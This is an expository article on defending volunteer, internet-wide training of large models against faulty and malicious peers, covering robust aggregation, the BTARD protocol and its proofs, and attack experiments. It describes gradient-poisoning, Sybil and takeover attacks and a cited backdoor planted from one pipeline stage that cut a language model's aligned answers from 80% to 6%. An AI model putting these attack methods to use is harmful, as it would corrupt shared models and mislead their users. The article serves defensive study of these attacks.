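# Tolerating malicious and faulty peers when volunteers train large models over the internet

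## How strangers train one model together, and how one of them can spoil it

Volunteer computing pools many people's idle computers to work on one large problem. Its best-known uses are scientific. Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues (2021), in *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations*, report that over 700,000 Folding@home volunteers supplied 2.43 exaFLOPs (about 2.4 billion billion operations a second) to COVID-19 research in April 2020. Work of that kind splits into independent pieces, so the project can reassign any piece that comes back wrong or not at all. When volunteers train a neural network, however, every participant's result goes into one shared model and everyone's next calculation starts from that model, so one participant's error reaches all the others within a step.

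Several groups have nonetheless trained networks this way. Early runs used a few dozen volunteers to train small language models. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments) over ordinary internet links. A *peer* is one participant in a run, with one or more computers, whom the others need not know or trust. The *operator* is the organisation that starts the run and controls its central services. The operator chooses who takes part in a *vetted run*, while anyone may join an *open run*. Most earlier large runs over the internet were vetted, but the run in *Covenant-72B* was open. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster*, a survey by Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), separates community-driven efforts of this sort from organisational ones. Strangers have to rely on each other's calculations mainly in the community-driven efforts.

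### One training step, and two ways to share it out

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, its *weights* or parameters. Training changes the weights in many small steps. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on many processors, breaks a step into a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimisation step. The forward pass runs a batch of examples through the model, and a formula compares the outputs with the right answers to give the *loss*, one number for how wrong the model was. The backward pass works out the *gradient*, a list with one entry per weight, which gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The *optimiser* then moves each weight a little way against its gradient. In the simplest version,

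x(t+1) = x(t) − γ · g(t),

where x is the list of weights, g the gradient and γ a small step size.

Each batch is a tiny sample of the data, so its gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the data. Two honest peers with different batches therefore send different vectors. Much of the difficulty in defending a run comes from this, because disagreement between peers does not prove that either is at fault.

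*Data parallelism* is the simpler way to divide the work. Each peer holds the whole model and computes a gradient on its own batch. The peers average their gradients and all apply the same update, which keeps their copies identical. (Some systems let each peer take many steps alone and then send the resulting change in its weights, a *pseudo-gradient*.) The drawback is that each peer needs enough memory to train the whole model. Hugging Face estimates that a model of 7 billion parameters needs 112 GB with the common Adam optimiser, which stores two extra running averages per weight, before counting intermediate results. A high-end data-centre processor such as Nvidia's H100 has 80 GB.

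*Pipeline parallelism* gets round this by splitting the model's layers into consecutive stages and giving each peer only one. The first stage turns text into *activations*, the intermediate numbers that the next layers take as input. Activations pass from stage to stage until the last stage computes the loss. Gradients with respect to the activations then travel back along the same route, and each peer uses them to compute the gradient for its own weights. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained the 8.6-billion-parameter model Pluralis-8B in seven such stages, and no contributor ever held the whole model. Many peers held copies of the same stage and periodically averaged their weights, so each stage also used data parallelism. The design resembles *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023), in which peers form temporary random pipelines and rebalance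 them after a failure.

### Averaging without a central server

Both arrangements need a way to average long vectors. The obvious way is to use a *parameter server*, a single machine that collects every peer's vector and sends back the average. With n peers and vectors of d numbers, it must receive n·d numbers per round and send as many back, so its connection becomes the bottleneck as the run grows.

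*All-reduce* is a family of procedures that peers use to average their vectors among themselves. The butterfly version assigns each peer one slice of the vector to average. Suppose 100 peers hold gradients with a billion entries each. Every peer cuts its gradient into 100 slices of 10 million entries and sends slice 1 to peer 1, slice 2 to peer 2 and so on. Peer 1 averages the copies of slice 1, including its own, and sends the result to the other 99 peers, which do the same with their assigned slices. Each peer sends 99 slices of its gradient and 99 copies of its finished average, 1.98 billion numbers in total. This is just under twice the gradient's length, and it stays below that limit however many peers join. A parameter server in the same run would receive 100 billion numbers.

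This saving weakens security, because nobody in a butterfly all-reduce sees anyone else's full gradient, and only peer 1 sees what went into the average of slice 1. The other 99 peers must trust that average unless they have some way to check it. In Avraham and colleagues' system, contributors only send data, and the operator's machines do all the averaging. They chose this for reliability, since a contributor who left mid-round would leave a slice without an average, but it also prevents contributors from falsifying one.

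Much of the published work in this area runs on Hivemind, an open-source PyTorch library for training one large model on hundreds of computers that belong to different universities, companies and volunteers. It has no master node. Peers find each other through a *distributed hash table*, a shared dictionary whose entries are stored on the peers' own machines. According to the Hivemind documentation, a newcomer needs the address of only one peer already in the network, and can then store values under a key or look up what others have stored. Every entry has an expiry time. If two entries conflict, the one that expires later is kept. Peers may delete expired entries, which removes data left by peers that are no longer in the network. In the system of Diskin and colleagues, the table holds the count of gradients so far and the groups for the next round of averaging. A few "backbone" peers with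 stable connections help newcomers join and store copies of the model. They can be cheap servers without a graphics processor (GPU), but at least one must be online at all times.

### What a data centre has and volunteers lack

Processors in a data centre exchange data at hundreds of gigabits per second, with delays of a few millionths of a second. Avraham and colleagues put volunteers' links at hundreds of megabits per second, with round trips of tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At that speed, one exchange of full gradients for a model with billions of parameters takes tens of minutes, whereas a whole training step in a data centre takes less than a second. Systems for volunteers therefore compress what they send, send it rarely, or both. Any defence against bad peers has to work within the same network limits. In *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues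 (2022) point out that most earlier protocols for tolerating such peers either passed every update through a trusted server or multiplied network traffic several times, which can outweigh what the extra volunteers contribute.

Volunteers' hardware can also range from gaming PCs to GPU servers, and a synchronous method runs only as fast as the slowest machine. Most household machines connect through a router that shares one internet address among several devices, so other peers cannot easily open a connection to them.

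Volunteer training must also cope with *churn*, peers joining and leaving while training goes on. The 40-day Pluralis-8B run used 330 contributor nodes and recorded 669 joins and 607 departures, about 32 such events a day. Data centres have failures too. Avraham and colleagues cite the training of Meta's Llama 3 405B, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs. But Meta could swap the faulty part and restart from the last saved copy, and no machine left for good without warning. Diskin and colleagues found that with several hundred volunteers, most training steps have at least one participant with network trouble, so a scheme that needs everybody to finish would usually fail. They have peers average in small groups and reshuffle the groups between rounds. With groups of m, the exact average over n peers takes log n / log m rounds (three rounds for 1,000 peers in groups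 of ten), and a peer that drops out disturbs only its own group.

The last difference is that contributors own their machines. A data centre's operator can open a machine, test its memory and read its logs, but the operator of a volunteer run sees only what each machine sends.

### Faults, malice and false identities

Computer scientists call a component *Byzantine* if it may behave in any way at all. The word comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals around an enemy city trying to agree on a plan by messenger while some of them are traitors. The paper deals with components that keep working but give conflicting information to different parts of the system, which are much harder to handle than a machine that goes silent.

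A *Byzantine peer* is one that may deviate from the protocol in any way, through a fault or through malice, and a *malicious peer* is a Byzantine peer that deviates on purpose. Researchers treat faults and malice together because a defence that holds against every possible behaviour also holds against faults such as an overheating graphics card. They also usually assume the worst about what Byzantine peers know. Gorbunov and colleagues, whose protocol has randomly chosen peers recompute each other's gradients, assume that Byzantine peers can see everything except the honest peers' private keys and the inner workings of the random draw. They also assume that Byzantine peers *collude*, meaning they act on a common plan, and that they make up less than half of the total.

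That last assumption is fragile on the internet, where anyone can easily create new identities. In a *Sybil attack*, one attacker poses as many peers to form a majority. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, showed that without a logically central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions about how equal the participants' resources are and how well they coordinate. In a vetted run, the operator is that authority; Diskin and colleagues, for example, admitted only people on an allowlist. An open run has to make identities hard to establish, for instance by requiring newcomers to do a lot of honest computation before their results count.

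### Why the average fails, and the first remedies

Suppose 100 honest peers each send +1 for a single weight, and one other peer sends −1000. The average is (100 − 1000)/101, or about −8.9, so the optimiser would move the weight in the wrong direction by almost nine times the correct distance.

A value like −1000 is easy to spot, but an attacker can reverse the average to exactly −1 by sending only −201. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves the general case. If the combined update is any weighted sum of the peers' vectors with no zero weights, one Byzantine peer that knows the other vectors can make the result equal any vector U. For the plain average of n vectors, it sends n·U minus the sum of the others. Adjusting the weights does not help unless one already knows whose weight to set to zero.

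*Robust aggregation* replaces the average with a rule that limits the effect of a minority of bad vectors. The simplest such rule takes the *median*, the middle value, separately for each entry of the gradient. In the example it is +1, and the attacker could send minus a billion without changing it. A close relative, the trimmed mean, drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, showed that the trimmed mean reaches, up to logarithmic factors, an error of order

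α/√n + 1/√(nm),

where m is now the number of machines, n the number of examples on each and α the Byzantine share. They also showed that this is the best possible order. The second term shrinks as more machines join. The first does not, so if attackers stay at a constant share of the crowd, they cost some accuracy that extra volunteers cannot win back.

Krum, a rule proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, compares whole vectors and uses one of them as the update. If up to f of n peers may be Byzantine, it scores each vector by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and picks the vector with the lowest score. Leaving out the farthest vectors guards against an attack that works when the score includes the distances to all the others. In that attack, one colluder sends an enormous vector, which moves the centre of the whole set far away, and a second places its vector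 at the new centre and is selected. The proof for Krum requires 2f + 2 < n, so 101 peers can include at most 49 Byzantine ones.

A second condition is much harder to meet. The true gradient must be longer than the typical noise in one honest peer's gradient multiplied by a factor that depends on n and f. With 101 peers, that factor is about 14 if one peer is Byzantine and about 500 if 49 are. Larger batches reduce the noise, but only in proportion to the square root of their size, and the gradient itself tends to shrink as the model improves.

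When honest vectors are widely scattered, attackers can hide among them. In an example from *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019), three honest peers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, whose mean is 0.1. Two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, so the weight moves the wrong way. Against Krum, the attackers all send the same vector, which is the honest average reversed and scaled down. With 49 attackers among 101 peers, Krum scores each vector by its distances to its 50 nearest neighbours and picks the one with the lowest score. For an attacker's vector, 48 of those neighbours are exact copies at distance zero, so only two distances add to its score, while all 50 can add to an honest vector's. Xie and colleagues prove that in this worst case, given enough honest peers, Krum selects the attackers' vector. The entries in that vector can all be small, so a filter on size would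 let it through.

### Where an attacker can act, and to what end

Malicious peers can do more than send false gradients. Gorbunov and colleagues also list attacks on the averaging and on other peers' reputations, and breaches of protocol such as refusing to send data to one particular peer so that nobody else notices. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a peer in a pipeline can corrupt the activations or activation gradients it passes on. The next stage uses these without averaging them with other peers' values, so the error is not diluted, and it may grow through several stages before it is large enough to notice.

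| Point of attack | What a malicious peer does | Why it is hard to spot |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Sends a false vector into the averaging | Honest vectors differ from each other too |
| The averaging | Returns a wrong average for its slice | The others never saw all the inputs to that slice |
| Activations | Passes corrupted values to the next stage, or corrupted gradients back | Suspicion may fall on an honest peer further along |
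| Data | Trains on altered examples, for instance with wrong labels | The arithmetic is correct for the examples used |
| Identity | Joins under many names | Each name can look like an ordinary newcomer |
| Accusations | Reports honest peers as cheats, or keeps demanding checks | Somebody must redo the work to learn who is lying |

In a butterfly all-reduce with 100 peers, a dishonest averager has complete control over 1% of the entries in the averaged gradient and none over the rest. A false gradient affects every entry, but robust aggregation can limit how far it moves any of them. If a system defends itself by expelling peers, attackers can try to get honest peers expelled through false accusations, and each success raises the attackers' share of the peers that remain.

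Some attackers try to slow or ruin the whole training run. If such a *disruption attack* works, the loss rises or stops falling, which everyone in the run can see. Others plant a *backdoor*, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, planted one from a single middle stage of a pipeline, and their trigger word cut the model's rate of aligned answers from 80% to 6%. Because a backdoor stays inactive on ordinary text, a healthy loss curve is poor evidence that a model has none.

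### What counts as evidence for a defence

A proof can cover every possible attack, including ones nobody has thought of yet, but only if its assumptions hold. Krum's proof assumes that noise stays below a level that real training may well exceed. Most theorems in this field are also about whether training converges, so they largely don't cover backdoors.

Attack experiments need no such assumptions. Researchers take a defence, let some peers misbehave in a particular way and measure the damage. One successful attack shows that a defence can fail, but a failed attack is weaker evidence that the defence works, because the next attacker may know the defence and design around it, as Xie and colleagues did with Krum. These experiments also tend to use small models and few peers, because someone has to pay for training runs that are meant to be damaged.

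Real runs test systems at scale and expose them to broken hardware and bad connections that nobody would think to simulate. Pluralis-8B finished after 607 departures, which is good evidence that its design tolerates churn. It is harder to infer that a design tolerates malicious peers, because a run may succeed through a strong defence or because it had no serious attacker, and outsiders can't tell which.

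## Randomly recomputing gradients, and what is proved about it

Gorbunov and colleagues proved convergence for BTARD (Byzantine-Tolerant All-Reduce), a protocol for data-parallel training among strangers without a central server or a trusted peer. In each step, the peers combine their gradients using a robust rule. Randomly chosen peers also recompute other peers' gradients, and all peers ban any cheats they find this way. Two impossibility results show why a robust rule is not enough without the bans, and why the protocol needs data that every peer can read.

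### Why robust averaging is not enough

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that a defence has to keep track of who sent what and when. They call an algorithm *permutation-invariant* if its result stays the same when someone shuffles the vectors among the peers in every round. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all have this property, because they use only the current round's vectors and ignore the senders' names. For any such algorithm, given enough peers, there is a training problem on which the final loss stays above its minimum by at least the order of

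δσ²/μ,

where δ is the Byzantine share of the peers, σ² the variance of the noise in an honest gradient, and μ a measure of how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. Further training does not remove this error.

Attackers can bias the median without sending an unusual value. Suppose training has nearly reached the minimum, so the true gradient for some weight is 0, and 80 honest peers send values scattered around 0 with a standard deviation of 5. Another 20 peers send values scattered just as widely around −2. The median of all 100 is now about −0.4 on average, so the weight drifts away from its best value until the honest gradients grow enough to cancel the push. A record of each peer's values would expose the attackers, because over 1,000 steps nearly every honest peer's average would lie within 0.5 of the true gradient and the attackers' averages would lie far below it.

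Karimireddy and colleagues' defence uses information from earlier steps through *momentum*. Each peer sends a running average of its own recent gradients, which reduces the noise in honest peers' gradients and makes a steady bias easier to detect. BTARD instead carries information between steps in its list of banned peers.

The other limit arises when peers train on different data. A vector unlike the rest may then come from an attacker or from an honest peer with rare examples, and the vectors alone are not enough to tell which. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves a corresponding lower bound. Let ζ² be the average squared distance between an honest peer's true gradient and the mean of all honest peers' true gradients. For every algorithm, there are cases in which the squared length of the gradient at the end of training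 is still at least of the order of δζ². Larger batches do not lower this bound, because ζ² measures differences between the peers' datasets, not sampling noise. The paper also describes an attack that needs no false gradients, in which every attacker copies the same honest peer so that this peer's data count several times. When 5 of 25 peers did this in training on handwritten digits, Krum's accuracy was 37% if the peers held different digits and 90% if they all drew from the same data.

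That paper's partial remedy, *bucketing*, averages the vectors in small random groups before applying a robust rule, which makes the rule's inputs more alike. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) shows that this works only on average over the random groupings. In an unlucky round with groups of two, each attacker lands in a different group and corrupts its average, which doubles the Byzantine share of the inputs. The limit disappears if all honest peers' gradients shrink to zero at the same point, as roughly happens when a model is large enough to fit everyone's data. Gorbunov and colleagues use a simpler solution, in which every peer samples from the whole of one public dataset, so ζ is zero.

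### One training step in BTARD

Public data also make it possible to check a peer's work. A program picks each batch using a *seed*, a number that determines all its random choices, and in BTARD every peer's seed is public. Anyone with the dataset and the current weights can therefore compute the gradient that a peer should have sent. Peers cannot choose their own seeds, so an attacker cannot search for one that selects genuine examples that push the model in the direction the attacker wants.

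The step starts like an ordinary butterfly all-reduce among n peers, except that each peer broadcasts a *hash* of every slice before sending any slices. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from the slice, and nobody can feasibly find a different slice with the same hash. Each recipient checks the slice it receives against the broadcast hash. Every broadcast carries the sender's digital signature, so nobody can forge another peer's messages, and the peers ban anyone who signs two contradictory messages.

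Each peer now has n copies of one slice and combines them with *CenteredClip*, a rule from Karimireddy and colleagues. The result is the vector x that solves

Σᵢ (gᵢ − x) · min{1, τ/‖gᵢ − x‖} = 0,

where gᵢ is peer i's copy of the slice, ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and τ is a limit set in advance. Each copy pulls x towards itself in proportion to its distance, but never with a strength above τ, and x is the point where the pulls balance. For 100 honest peers that send +1 and one attacker that sends −1000, CenteredClip with τ = 1 gives 0.99 in place of the average of −8.9, and it would give the same if the attacker sent minus a billion. It copes less well with a large minority: with 49 attackers among 101 peers, x drops to about 0.06.

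If τ is very large, nothing gets clipped and x is the plain average. As τ approaches zero, x approaches the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. Karimireddy and colleagues didn't simply use a median because, when honest values are skewed, it differs from the mean even if nobody cheats. In one of their examples the mean is 1.5 and the median is about 1.26, and adding more peers doesn't close the gap. They proved that, with up to 10% Byzantine peers, the expected squared distance between CenteredClip's result and the honest average is at most of the order of δσ², which is the best order any rule can achieve.

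A dishonest aggregator might return an arbitrary vector instead of following the rule. The other peers could catch it by collecting all n copies of the slice and solving the equation themselves, but doing that for every slice would require each peer to download n whole gradients. BTARD avoids this by using the fact that the equation is a sum with one term per peer, and each peer can compute its own term once it has received x. The peers agree on a random direction z, and each broadcasts a single number, the inner product of z with its term. If x is correct, these numbers add up to zero. Otherwise the terms add up to a nonzero error vector, and the numbers add up to zero only if z is exactly orthogonal to that vector, which has probability zero.

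The aggregator must not know z when it chooses x. If it knew that z would be (0.8, 0.6), it could choose an x with an error of (3, −4), which the check would miss because 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0. So it has to broadcast a hash of x before the peers draw z.

Colluders can pass this test in one way. An accomplice reports a false inner product that brings the sum back to zero, and the aggregator, which holds the accomplice's slice and should object, stays silent. No immediate check catches them. But anyone can recompute the accomplice's gradient and derive the correct inner product from it, so a later check of the accomplice can expose them both, and the peers then ban both.

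All this adds little traffic. Each peer sends and receives O(d) numbers in gradient slices, as in an ordinary butterfly all-reduce, where d is the length of the gradient and O(·) means "up to a constant factor". It also broadcasts O(n) hashes, inner products and distances, where n is the number of peers. Every peer needs all of these values, so the total traffic per peer is O(d + n²). With 100 peers and a billion weights, a peer receives roughly 30,000 of these small values per step, compared with almost two billion numbers in the slices. The n² part would match the gradient in size only at around 32,000 peers.

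### Drawing lots without a trusted referee

Choosing the direction z and choosing which peers to check both require random numbers that no attacker can predict or bias. The peers generate these numbers together, using a protocol that extends Blum's "coin flipping by telephone" (1983) from two parties to many.

1. Each peer picks a secret random string of bits and broadcasts a hash of it, computed together with the peer's identifier and a second random string.
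2. When all the hashes have arrived, every peer reveals its strings, and the others check them against its hash.
3. Everyone combines the secret strings bit by bit. A bit of the result is 1 if an odd number of peers have a 1 in that place.

One honest peer is enough to make the result random, because changing any bit of its string changes the result, and the attackers had to commit to their own strings before they saw the honest peer's. The identifier keeps an attacker from reusing someone else's hash, and the second string keeps it from finding the secret by hashing a long list of guesses. However, whoever reveals last can work out the result before the others and, if they dislike it, force a new toss by refusing to reveal. BTARD bans anyone who breaks off and starts again without them.

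Peers send out their gradient hashes before the toss, so an attacker has to decide whether to cheat without knowing if it will be checked in that step, and it cannot swap in a true gradient afterwards. If the toss came first, an attacker would send a true gradient when it expected a check and a false one when it did not, and validators would see only true gradients.

The toss selects m validators and m targets. The validators here are ordinary peers. Each one skips its own next gradient and recomputes the one its target reported in the step just finished, so checking takes m/n of the total computing power. Peers can run the toss and the checks in the background while they compute the next gradients, which leaves two points in each step where they have to wait for one another.

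### Accusations and mutual removal

A validator that finds a mismatch broadcasts an accusation. All the peers then recompute the disputed gradient, and ban the accused if the gradient was wrong or the accuser if it was right. They don't need a vote, because everyone does the same calculation on the same public data. Attackers could waste the whole group's time with false accusations, but each one gets one of their peers banned. Attackers can also approve each other's false gradients when the random draw pairs them, and the protocol doesn't punish this.

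Some offences leave no public evidence. If peer A never sends its slice to peer B, only A and B know. B may then demand that the group remove both of them. Attackers can use this rule against honest peers, but they lose one of their own each time. If they start as a minority, their share falls with each removal. For example, 7 attackers among 16 peers (44%) become 6 among 14 (43%). They cannot gain a majority this way, but they could still ruin the run, since seven attackers could remove seven honest peers along with themselves and leave only two.

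Gorbunov and colleagues reason that every mutual removal removes at least one attacker. That is true by definition if a peer with a failed connection counts as Byzantine. But when the link between two well-meaning volunteers breaks and one of them invokes the rule, the run loses both volunteers without losing an attacker. Network problems are so common among volunteers that a strict timeout could soon empty a run with no attackers.

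### The odds of catching a cheat

In the main tests by Gorbunov and colleagues, 7 of 16 peers are malicious and each step has one validator. The validator and its target are two different peers drawn at random, so there are 16 × 15 = 240 possible draws. A draw catches a cheat only if the validator is honest and the target is malicious. If all seven attack, this happens in 9 × 7 = 63 of the 240 draws, or about 26%. The chance that all seven go uncaught for ten steps is about 5%.

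A given attacker has a 9 in 240 (3.75%) chance of being caught each time it sends a false gradient, so it can expect to send about 27 before it is removed. Cheating less often does not change this number, because an attacker that sends a false gradient in one step out of ten lasts about ten times as long.

Bans take longer as fewer attackers remain. The first takes about four steps on average. The last takes ten, because only one of the ten remaining peers is an attacker and the single validator usually checks someone else. All seven bans together take about 37 steps on average, and in the paper's own tests they usually took fewer than 150. A second validator would double each attacker's odds of being caught to 7.5%, and checking would take an eighth of the computing power instead of a sixteenth.

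### What the convergence theorems say

A neural network's loss is *non-convex*, meaning that it can have many valleys, and no theorem promises that training will find the deepest. The usual goal is a point where the gradient has almost vanished. Gorbunov and colleagues bound the number of steps BTARD needs before the expected squared length of the gradient is at most ε². If every honest peer knows exactly how many attackers are active in each step, the number is of the order of

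LΔ₀/ε² + LΔ₀σ²/(nε⁴) + nδσ²/(mε²).

If they do not know, it is of the order of

LΔ₀/ε² + LΔ₀σ²/(nε⁴) + n²δσ²/(mε²).

The first term is the bound for training with noiseless gradients. It grows with L, which measures how abruptly the gradient can change from point to point, and with Δ₀, the gap between the starting loss and a lower bound on the loss. The middle term comes from gradient noise, and it falls as n grows because more peers average out more noise. Together, these two terms are the known bound for ordinary parallel training with no attackers. The attackers add the last term. Since nδ is the number of attackers, b, this term equals bσ²/(mε²) in the first bound and n times as much in the second. In both bounds it falls as the number of validators m rises.

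The last term stays small because the expected number of violations is limited. Every violation is either detected at once or can be found by a validator. An honest validator checks a given violation with probability of about m/n. The exact figure is slightly lower because some validators are malicious, but under the theorem's conditions the difference is at most a tenth. An attacker therefore commits about n/m violations on average before it is banned, and b attackers commit about nb/m in total. With 100 peers, five validators and nine attackers, that is about 180 violations, regardless of how long the run lasts.

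The protocol also limits the damage in any one step, so the expected total damage is fixed and matters less in a longer run. Halving ε therefore multiplies the noise term by 16 but the attackers' term by only 4, and for a small enough ε the attackers' term is negligible next to the noise term. The momentum method of Karimireddy and colleagues bans nobody, so attackers can keep interfering in every step. Its attackers' term is of order δσ²/ε⁴, which grows as fast as the noise term when ε shrinks.

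The second bound is the relevant one for volunteers, because nobody knows how many attackers are active. Its proof sets τ to infinity, which turns CenteredClip into the plain average. This avoids having to choose a finite τ. The right value depends on the number of attackers, and a fixed one distorts the result a little even in steps where nobody cheats, so training would stop short of full accuracy. Instead of clipping, the proof relies on a distance check. Each peer reports whether its own slice lies further from the returned average than about four times the typical noise in a slice. If more than half of the peers say yes, all of them redo the averaging of that slice. False alarms are rare in a large run, occurring in at most about one step in 66 when 200 peers compute gradients. The paper's experiments use a finite τ, so they test a different version of the protocol from the one this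 bound covers.

The bounds also leave out large constants. The attackers' term has a factor of about 92,000 in the first proof and about 330 in the second. With fewer than roughly 280 peers, these constants make the bound for an unknown number of attackers the lower of the two, although not knowing the number does not help the defence. The first proof takes a factor of 4,000 from the guarantee for CenteredClip, and Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to tighten that factor.

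Three further conditions restrict what the theorems cover. First, the number of attackers can be at most a tenth of the number of peers that are not validators. With 16 peers and one validator, that allows a single attacker, so the proofs do not cover the tests with seven. Second, very large errors in the gradients must be rare, which Gorbunov and colleagues call unrealistic for some language tasks, such as training the language model BERT. For cases where such errors are common, they prove separate theorems about a version of BTARD that clips gradients, but only for convex losses, where every local minimum is a global minimum. Language models have non-convex losses and often have such errors, so neither set of theorems quite fits them. Third, the non-convex proofs are about plain gradient descent, not the adaptive optimisers people usually use to train language models.

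Like most convergence theorems, these also leave open whether 180 limited pushes, all in a direction of the attackers' choosing, could plant a backdoor.

### Letting newcomers in

The protocol described so far can remove peers but not add them. To admit new ones without exposing the system to a Sybil attack, Gorbunov and colleagues propose requiring each identity to do as much computing as an honest peer.

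A newcomer starts on probation. It computes gradients on the batches determined by its public seeds and writes the signed hashes to a public record. The other peers check some of these gradients but leave them out of the average, and they do not let the newcomer aggregate slices or validate. It becomes a full member once randomly chosen validators have approved T of its entries. A single wrong or missing hash, during probation or later, leads to a ban. Copying another peer's hashes would not help, since every peer has different batches.

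On average, probation takes T·n/(m(1 − δ)) steps. With 100 peers (n), ten validators (m), a fifth of the peers malicious (δ) and T = 20, it takes 250 steps. A newcomer's work during probation is used only to vet it and doesn't contribute to the model.

Suppose an attacker with one graphics card splits it between two identities, computing an honest gradient for each half of the time. Each identity must pass T checks to become a member, and it passes each check with probability ½. With T = 10, the attacker can expect about 0.002 members on average, and the chance that both identities get in is about one in a million. Running a single identity honestly would get it one member for certain, so its best plan is to run only as many identities as it has machines. Because an attacker can keep trying, T must be large enough that success is unlikely even over many attempts.

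The rule ties influence to computing power, so an attacker with enough machines can still take control of the run. At any time, the run may have up to half as many newcomers on probation as it has full members. If it starts with 100 honest members, an attacker could bring in 50 machines, then 75 more once those have qualified, and hold 125 of the 225 places. With that majority, it could remove all the honest peers through mutual removal, losing one of its own peers for each. The attacker can do this with slightly less hardware than the honest peers have, because its validators can approve each other without doing the calculation and use that time to support extra identities.

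A banned attacker can also now return repeatedly under new names, serving another probation each time, so the expected number of violations over a long run has no fixed limit. The convergence theorems require such a limit, so they do not apply here. Gorbunov and colleagues call the admission rule a heuristic and prove no convergence for it. They advise making T large enough for the model to recover from one attack, and make some progress, before the same attacker can qualify again.

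### The assumptions against two open runs

Two open runs from 2026, neither of which used BTARD, suggest how realistic its assumptions are. Avraham and colleagues trained Pluralis-8B mostly on consumer hardware, while *Covenant-72B* describes a run with far more powerful peers.

| What BTARD assumes | Pluralis-8B | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Most peers are honest (nine in ten for the proofs) | Unknown; a central gatekeeper checks each node's software | Unknown; a validator scores updates and chooses which to use |
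| The set of attackers is fixed | 669 joins and 607 departures in 40 days | Peers join and leave freely |
| Everyone can read all the data | Yes, educational web text | Yes, mostly web text, split into assigned portions |
| Arithmetic repeats exactly | Doubtful, with many types of graphics card | Not needed, since nobody repeats the calculation exactly |
| Every peer holds the whole model | No, only one of seven stages | Yes, on at least eight Nvidia B200 processors |

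Open data is the easiest assumption to meet, and both runs met it. Requiring open data rules out joint training on private records, but large language models are trained mostly on public text. In the Covenant-72B run, each peer trained on its own portion of the data. If the portions are random samples of the same text, the differences between them are mostly sampling noise, so the limit that applies when peers' data differ hardly matters.

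An honest majority is much harder to confirm, because BTARD counts identities, and one person in an open run can control many of them. Expensive hardware makes each identity cost more, but it also keeps the number of peers low, so an attacker needs fewer identities for a majority.

A fixed set of attackers is a strong assumption because the set must include every peer that will ever deviate. A machine whose memory fails in the fifth week counts as Byzantine from the first day. In a long run on household machines, the share that fails at some point could easily exceed a tenth. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if different peers can be Byzantine in each round, their impossibility result applies to every algorithm, with or without memory. They suggest registering all participants beforehand, which an open run by definition does not do. BTARD's probation slows the turnover of attackers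 but does not stop it, and it burdens honest volunteers with unreliable machines. The 330 contributor nodes of Pluralis-8B joined about twice each on average. Under BTARD, a node that dropped out and came back would have to start its probation again.

Exact arithmetic is necessary because a hash changes completely when the last digit of one number changes. Different graphics cards can round differently, so a validator could accuse an honest peer, and peers with mixed hardware might disagree about whom to ban. Gorbunov and colleagues ran their language-model tests on cloud machines with identical processors, where this problem would hardly arise. The theory also assumes that aggregators solve the CenteredClip equation exactly, although in practice they stop at a small tolerance. In the Covenant-72B run, the validator applied a peer's update to the model and measured whether the loss on a small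 batch fell. Rounding hardly affects this test, but the resulting score doesn't prove cheating, and the peers must trust whoever runs the validator.

BTARD assumes that each peer holds the whole model, which limits who can take part. By Hugging Face's estimate of memory needs, a gaming card with 24 GB could train a model of at most 1.5 billion parameters. Every peer in Covenant-72B did hold the whole model, but each needed at least eight data-centre processors. A BTARD validator needs all the weights to recompute a gradient. In a pipeline, a peer's gradient also depends on activations that other peers sent, which nobody can derive from a public seed without running the rest of the model, so BTARD's guarantees do not extend to runs like Pluralis-8B. BTARD's peers also exchange full gradients in every step, which both runs avoided to save bandwidth.

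## Attack experiments where gradients are shared at every step

Gorbunov and colleagues tested BTARD with almost half of the peers malicious, although their proofs allow for only about a tenth. The evidence that the protocol can withstand a larger malicious minority therefore comes from these experiments.

### Seven malicious peers out of sixteen

The smaller test trained ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. Sixteen peers each processed eight pictures per step. Seven of them behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then sent false gradients at every step until the others banned them. When a malicious peer was drawn as validator, it accused nobody. The researchers tried six attacks and later repeated three of them on a language model.

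| Attack | What each malicious peer sends | Repeated on the language model? |
|---|---|---|
| Sign flipping | Its true gradient, reversed and multiplied by 1,000 | Yes |
| Random direction | A huge vector in one random direction that all attackers share | Yes |
| Label flipping | A gradient computed with wrong labels (category 0 becomes 9, 1 becomes 8 and so on) | Yes |
| Delayed gradient | Its true gradient from 1,000 steps earlier | No |
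| Inner product manipulation | The honest peers' average gradient, multiplied by −0.1 or −0.6 | No |
| "A little is enough" | A vector slightly to one side of the honest average | No |

A real system could reject the vectors in the first two rows for their size alone. Gorbunov and colleagues left out such a filter to see how well clipping works without it. Inner product manipulation does little harm to a plain average. If seven attackers send −0.6 times the honest gradient, the average of all 16 vectors is still 0.3 times the honest gradient, so training slows but keeps its direction. *Fall of Empires* introduced this attack to target the median and Krum.

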